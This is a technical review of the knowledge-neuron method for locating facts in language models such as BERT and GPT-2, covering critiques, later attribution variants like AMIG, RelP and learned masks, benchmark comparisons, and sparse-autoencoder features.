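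The 2021 version gives three examples of successful edits but no success rate. One edit changed BERT's completion of "Steve Jobs works for" from "Microsoft" to "Apple", and the other two corrected the official language of Haiti and the programming language of a piece of software. Early critics suspected that these examples were hand-picked. They also noted that every edit replaced a wrong answer with a right one, to which BERT had likely already given a fair amount of probability.

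In 2022, Dai and colleagues edited the knowledge neurons for a sample of facts. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with 0% when they edited random neurons as a control. Using a sample addresses the concern about hand-picked examples, and the control shows that it matters which neurons one edits.

The edit's success is weaker evidence that the neurons held the old answer. Adding the vector for "Paris" to the value of any neuron that is active on a prompt pushes the output towards "Paris", whatever the neuron contained before. Most random neurons are probably close to inactive on a given prompt, so editing them has almost no effect. Making the same edit to the most active neurons would be a fairer control, because it would distinguish finding where BERT stores a fact from finding a convenient place to write a new one.

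Dai and colleagues also tried to erase four whole relations, such as place of birth, by overwriting the value vectors of neurons shared by at least five of the relation's facts. In 2021 they replaced these vectors with the word vector of the unknown-word token. This cut accuracy on the four relations by 39% to 60%, though accuracy on two of them had been below 3% to begin with. Early critics thought this replacement might have damaged the model more generally. In 2022 Dai and colleagues used zeros instead.

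Edits of this kind have succeeded less often in other tests. Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues, where success rates ranged from 1.66% to 47.86%, depending on the model and the dataset. In Niu and colleagues' own grammatical tests, suppression rarely changed BERT's decision. On the set with the largest effect, BERT preferred the correct form in 100% of cases before suppression and 94.8% after. They infer that the neurons carry a lot of information but that "the final decision still lies with the rest of the model".

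The effects also didn't follow the rules of grammar exactly. Suppressing the plural neuron made BERT less likely to predict "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often goes with plural ones. Niu and colleagues take this to mean that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together. They conclude that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge of facts or grammar.

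Niu and colleagues support their argument with results from a different editing method, ROME, which rewrites the weights of a single feed-forward layer. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL give Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. They argue that the edits changed something tied to particular words, whereas knowledge should still hold when a word is replaced with a synonym.

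A defender of knowledge neurons has reasonable answers to much of this. BERT made no mistakes on the agreement test before suppression, so it probably favored the correct answers by a wide enough margin that it could lose one neuron and still get them right. A fact can also be stored both in a neuron and somewhere else. And BERT learned everything it can do from which words occur together, so if reliance on word co-occurrence rules out knowledge, it does so for the whole model, and the dispute is then about the meaning of "knowledge", not about neurons.

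The failed reversals can be explained similarly. A table that lists Ottawa as Canada's capital stores that fact even if nobody can search the table by city. Whether a model draws the consequences of an edit depends on the entire network. ROME also doesn't use the neurons that Dai's method finds.

These answers defend the modest claim that a neuron holds an association the model can use. Even then, the model should be able to use the association in more than one wording. The erasure test by Chen and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this, because the damage was often limited to one wording, though BERT might differ from the models they used.

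Balogh goes further than Niu and colleagues and denies that the top-scoring neurons supply the answer. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. In Balogh's account, attention has already delivered the answer by the last layer, and these neurons shift the prediction back towards common words. Removing attention heads lowered the answer's probability by 1.4 points. Copying the 20 neurons' activations from a prompt about one country into a prompt about another never transferred the first country's capital, although Balogh tried this on only five pairs.

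This experiment probably doesn't test the neurons that Dai's method would select. Dai's threshold keeps only neurons with positive scores, but Balogh's appendix doesn't specify whether the ranking used signed scores or their absolute values. If it used absolute values, the top 20 would include neurons that work against the answer, and removing those should help. The 8-point rise makes this the more likely reading, though interactions among the 20 neurons could also produce a rise.

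Another of Balogh's experiments doesn't depend on the ranking. Using 160 factual prompts, Balogh added up what the layer's roughly 3,040 other neurons contribute to the output, starting with the largest. The correct answer reached the top ten for 18 prompts, mostly ones with few plausible completions, such as "300,000 km per". It didn't reach the top ten for any of the 15 prompts about capitals.

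This is fairly good evidence that the last layer of GPT-2 Small doesn't hold capitals in a form it can supply by itself. The evidence doesn't extend easily to other layers, and Balogh accepts earlier findings that feed-forward layers in the middle of a model promote correct answers. Balogh also leaves open whether the neurons Dai and colleagues found in BERT store facts.

In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues from her research group. They compared methods that trace a prediction to neurons with methods that trace it to training examples, on tasks such as fact checking and question answering. They tested the important neurons by activating them and by suppressing them, and found that most feed-forward neurons could be removed without changing the model's predictions much.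 Augenstein takes this to contradict the assumption that most of a model's knowledge is in these neurons. Like Balogh, she suspects attention, and suggests that attention weights may hold more of the knowledge.

The finding counts against that broad assumption more than against Dai's narrower claim. If about four neurons out of 36,864 carried a given fact, removing most of the others should have little effect on it. Yu and colleagues also restricted their analysis to what Augenstein calls "MLP classification layers", in models trained for particular tasks. A model can often choose correctly between a few labels after losing information it would need to name a city.

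## Later versions of the method and comparisons with other scores

Since 2021, researchers have changed the model, the starting value, the quantity whose gradient they add up, and the score. Most report an improvement, but they often use their own measures, so the gains are hard to compare.

### Other models and another starting value

The replication library extends the search to GPT-2 and to the GPT-Neo models from the research group EleutherAI. These models predict the next word, so the library scores neurons at the last position of the prompt, and the answer must come immediately after it. The library also supports answers of several tokens by computing integrated gradients once per token and averaging the results.

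Averaging over a word's tokens can favor neurons that only help complete the word after its first token. Suppose a model splits "Dublin" into "Dub" and "lin". One neuron raises only the probability of "Dub", by 0.10, and another raises only the probability of "lin", by 0.20. The second neuron gets the higher average, 0.10 against 0.05, although it may only help complete the spelling once "Dub" is in place.

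On BERT, the library's suppression and amplification results are much like those of the 2021 paper, except that suppressing a fact's neurons affects unrelated facts slightly more. The library's documentation gives a likely reason, which is that the code took any other PARAREL entry as the "unrelated" fact without checking that it had a different relation. This explanation is consistent with the finding that facts with the same relation share about 30% of their neurons.

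A more substantial revision comes from Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*. They worked with multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, and argued that a starting value of zero ignores the differences between the two kinds of model. Their method, Architecture-adapted Multilingual Integrated Gradients (AMIG), replaces one word of the prompt at a time with a token that carries little information. This is the mask marker in BERT and the end-of-sequence marker in GPT. The neuron's activation on the altered prompt becomes the starting value $w'$:

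$$\text{Attr}_i(w) = (\overline{w} - w') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(w' + \alpha(\overline{w} - w')\big)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\overline{w}$ is the normal activation, $F$ is the probability of the correct answer, and $i$ is the word replaced. AMIG adds up the scores for all the words and divides by the total for the layer.

The new starting value changes what the score measures. For example, two neurons might both have an activation of 2 on a prompt about Ireland's capital. The first has that activation on any prompt, and each unit of activation adds 0.05 to the probability of "Dublin". The second drops to zero if either "Ireland" or "capital" is missing, and each unit adds 0.03. With a starting value of zero, the first neuron scores 0.10 and the second scores 0.06. With AMIG's starting values, the first scores zero because no single word changes its activation, and the second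 scores 0.06 for each of the two words, or 0.12 in total. This seems an advantage if the aim is to exclude neurons that are active on everything, like those Balogh found in GPT-2 Small.

However, Chen and colleagues approximate this integral with a printed sum that uses the multiplier $\overline{w}$ instead of $\overline{w} - w'$, which may be a slip in the notation. If their code does the same, the advantage mostly disappears. For a neuron with a linear effect, every word then contributes the same score as starting from zero, so the order of such neurons within a layer doesn't change.

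Dividing each neuron's score by its layer's total also makes it easier for layers with little overall effect to contribute knowledge neurons, which isn't obviously desirable. For example, a neuron that scores 0.002 in a layer that totals 0.01 gets the same result, 0.2, as one that scores 0.10 in a layer that totals 0.50.

To compare AMIG with Dai's method, Chen and colleagues divided the average change in the probability of the relevant answer by the average change for an irrelevant fact. They did this once for suppression and once for amplification, then added the two ratios.

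| Model and language | Dai's method | AMIG | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT, English | 3.944 | 4.035 | 2.31% |
| Multilingual GPT, English | 5.207 | 5.603 | 7.61% |
| Multilingual BERT, Chinese | 5.579 | 10.285 | 84.34% |
| Multilingual GPT, Chinese | 5.439 | 7.859 | 44.49% |

The gains are small in English and large in Chinese. Neurons that affected every fact equally would score 2 on this measure, so even the better English result for BERT means the relevant answer changed only about twice as much as an irrelevant one. In the 2021 paper, the relevant answer changed about 95 times as much for suppression alone (37.03% against 0.39%). The models, prompts and exact measures differ, but the gap is big enough to doubt that the specificity Dai and colleagues first reported carries over to other settings.

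Chen and colleagues also searched for pairs of knowledge neurons that can stand in for each other, so that suppressing either one barely lowers the answer's probability but suppressing both lowers it a lot. They found such pairs in ordinary BERT and GPT-2 as well as in the multilingual models. These pairs are a reason to scale a whole layer together, as Dai's released code almost certainly does, because a score based on removing one neuron at a time would be near zero for both neurons in such a pair.

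### Other targets

Integrated gradients can use targets other than the probability of a correct fact. In *The Devil Is in the Neurons* (2024), Liu and colleagues used the gap between the probabilities of two demographic answers, so high-scoring neurons are those that widen the gap. The same year, in *IRCAN*, Shi and colleagues looked for neurons that help a model use a passage in its prompt. They integrated from each neuron's activation without the passage to its activation with the passage.

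Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) stay closest to Dai's original method in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*. They look for neurons that help a model recognise social bias, using yes-or-no questions such as "Do you think that race influences problem-solving skills?", where the expected answer is "No". They replace the probability of "Dublin" in Dai's formula with the probability of "No" and leave the rest unchanged. They also keep Dai's threshold and sharing rule, applying them separately for race, gender and religion and then combining the results.

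Paraphrases of a fact share a subject and an answer, whereas these questions cover 25 topics, from problem-solving to leadership, and have different expected answers. Each topic appears in three question types, two of which expect "Yes" and one "No". A neuron that raises the probability of "Yes" after any question could therefore pass on two-thirds of the questions. A 50% sharing rule would keep it, but a 70% rule would not. Balancing the expected answers would be a simple way to make the search less dependent on the sharing percentage.

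Pan and colleagues then multiply the activations of the chosen neurons while the model generates text. In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced bias more consistently than the seven other methods they tried, with little loss of accuracy on reasoning tests. 45 questions were enough to find the neurons. These results are good evidence that the neurons are useful for changing behaviour, but weaker evidence that they hold knowledge about bias, for the same reasons that suppression and amplification don't settle whether a neuron stores a fact.

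### Scores that need fewer passes

Integrated gradients is slow because it needs a gradient at every step of the path. Yu and Ananiadou avoid gradients in their 2024 paper *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They add a neuron's contribution $v$ to the hidden state $h$ that enters its block, pass the result straight to the output layer, and measure how much the log probability of the answer $w$ rises:

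$$\text{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid h + v) - \log p(w \mid h)$$

The method is static, meaning that it uses values from one ordinary run and never changes a neuron to see how the later layers respond. It extends Geva and colleagues' technique of reading value vectors through the output layer by also accounting for the hidden state to which each vector is added. Because the score uses a logarithm, raising the answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much to the score as raising it from 0.40 to 0.80, which favors neurons in layers where the answer is still unlikely.

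A search for neurons that directly promote the answer can miss neurons in early layers that matter only because they activate later ones. Yu and Ananiadou therefore search twice, first for the "value neurons" that promote the answer directly, and then for the "query neurons" that activate them.

RelP, short for relevance patching, still uses gradients but needs only one backward pass. It runs the model normally, then computes the gradient through a simplified copy in which the nonlinear steps act as constant multipliers. For Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues freeze the scaling factor in each normalisation step, the attention weights, and the sigmoid inside SiLU, the function this model uses where BERT uses gelu. A neuron's score is its activation times the gradient in the simplified model.

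SiLU multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, so an input of 2 gives $2 \times 0.881 = 1.762$. The true gradient there is 1.091, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which is more than the output. With the sigmoid frozen, the gradient is 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives exactly 1.762. RelP's fourth rule halves the gradient where two numbers are multiplied, as in each Llama neuron's activation, because gradient times input would otherwise credit the full product to each number. Together these rules keep the total credit constant from layer to layer without integration.

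Because RelP freezes the attention weights, it doesn't count any effect a neuron has by changing which words a later attention head draws on.

Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement, in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb must be "have", not "has". They ranked neurons on 300 training pairs, kept the highest-scoring neurons, and set all the others to their average activations. They then measured how much of the model's original preference for the correct verb remained, relative to setting every neuron to its average. They call this measure faithfulness, with 1 as a perfect score. As a second check, they removed the highest-scoring neurons instead to see whether the preference disappeared.

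With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests, in a model with about 459,000 neurons at each token position. Integrated gradients, with 10 backward passes, needed more neurons to do as well. Unlike Dai's method, the main experiment started each path from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number, but RelP also did better when both methods used a starting value of zero.

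This test covers grammatical agreement rather than facts, and agreement may well depend on fewer or more general neurons than recalling the capital of Ireland does. The test does support one of Dai's choices, scoring the units between the two layers of the feed-forward network. Sets of neurons chosen there were about a hundredth the size of sets chosen from the network's output, with similar faithfulness.

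Arora and colleagues also used RelP alone to study 50 factual questions, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. For that question they found 257 high-scoring neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. Suppressing a group connected with Texas made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the strength of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. That neuron seems specific to the relation, like many of those in BERT, since it affects answers about many states.

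### Head-to-head tests

All these comparisons share a basic problem, which is that nobody knows which neurons are the right ones. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, address this with a benchmark called INJ. They train a small, chosen subset of a model's weights on a new piece of information, then check whether each method can find those weights. Their second benchmark, DEL, uses text that the model memorised during its original training. They remove the neurons that a method has found for a passage and measure how much of the model's memory of that passage is lost.

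INJ has a known answer, but a model may store planted information differently from what it learned in ordinary training. DEL uses naturally memorised text, but a method can score well on it by picking any neurons whose removal does damage. Chang and colleagues tested five methods on four models, from GPT-2 to the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, and the two benchmarks ranked the methods consistently, which is reassuring because their weaknesses differ.

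Integrated gradients was one of the five methods, but the ones that stood out came from network pruning, which aims to remove parts of a model without harming it. One of these, Hard Concrete, learns a mask that selects which neurons to keep. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) notes that in the DEL results, removing the neurons found for one passage often affected the model's memory of others. Recalling a memorised passage differs from recalling a relational fact because the model has to reproduce the exact wording, but a search that can't isolate one passage may also have trouble isolating one fact.

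Learned masks also lead in the newest neuron-level comparison, by Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*. Their method starts with a score of zero for every neuron and trains the scores in repeated steps:

1. Choose at random how many neurons, $k$, to keep.
2. Turn the scores into a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$.
3. Mix each neuron's normal activation with its activation on a contrasting prompt, using more of the normal one where the mask is higher.
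4. Adjust the scores to make the model more likely to keep its original answer.

Because $k$ keeps changing, the scores have to produce a good ranking at every size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that with plain gradient descent, the first update, averaged over the random choices, is a version of integrated gradients. This version gives more weight to the middle of the path and subtracts the average score. The method therefore starts roughly from integrated gradients, and the later steps let it correct the ranking based on the effects of changing many neurons together.

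The main measure is the average faithfulness as the share of units kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. Each neuron column below shows an average over four tasks on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column covers whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, on 12 combinations of model and task.

| Score | Neurons, agreement | Neurons, arithmetic | Whole components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.25 | not listed |
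| Single gradient | 1.77 | 1.21 | 0.46 |
| RelP | not listed | not listed | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.81 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| Simple learned mask | 6.05 | 3.48 | 1.48 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 6.50 | 5.94 | 2.06 |

For neurons, integrated gradients is no better overall than a single gradient. Both methods used the same number of backward passes, so the single gradient covered ten times as many examples. This is the closest test of whether Dai's 20 steps are worth the extra computation, and it suggests that running more prompts might be a better use of the time. The evidence is indirect because these experiments vary the model's input along the path instead of the activations, and they rank neurons for a whole task instead of one fact.

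For whole components, integrated gradients scores 0.82 with five steps, 1.30 with ten and 1.29 with thirty. It also beats RelP on components, the reverse of the result on neurons. RelP's frozen attention may be part of the reason, since a related method that passes credit through the attention weights scores 1.32.

The large margins for learned masks need careful interpretation. A score above 1 means that the model favors its original answer more strongly than the intact model did, which can happen if the ranking leaves out neurons that work against that answer. Leaving out such neurons is a different goal from finding the neurons the model normally relies on. The measure also provides little information about very small sets because it starts at 0.1% of the units. In BERT-base, that would be 37 neurons, about nine times as many as Dai's method keeps.

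Because large sets dominate this measure, Arora, Acharya and colleagues add another, compactness, which gives more weight to small sets and counts how often the model still prefers the right answer. Integrated gradients does well on compactness. Their standard method is either ahead of it or close behind, depending on the type of unit, and they need to favour small values of $k$ in training to beat it. For whole components the two are almost level, at 0.48 and 0.47, while RelP scores 0.26. Compactness is probably the more relevant measure for Dai's method, which is meant to find a handful of neurons. Integrated gradients can also score a single prompt without training, whereas the learned ranking for neurons took 5,000 training steps per task.

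### Neurons or learned features

Another objection is that neurons are the wrong units to score, whatever the scoring method. In *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), Chen and colleagues argue for using features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and the hope is that each feature responds to only one. Chen and colleagues report that features influence the model's factual answers more than knowledge neurons do, are easier to interpret, and separate related facts from unrelated ones more clearly.

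Using features requires training an autoencoder, and its reconstruction of the activations is never exact, so some of the model's behaviour falls into an error term that no feature explains. The advantage of features may also depend partly on how researchers choose the neurons. On subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found that features gave somewhat smaller sets than neurons when they ranked both with integrated gradients, but the gap closed when they switched to RelP. Repeating that comparison on PARAREL facts would show whether knowledge neurons do worse because they are neurons or because integrated gradients selects the wrong ones.
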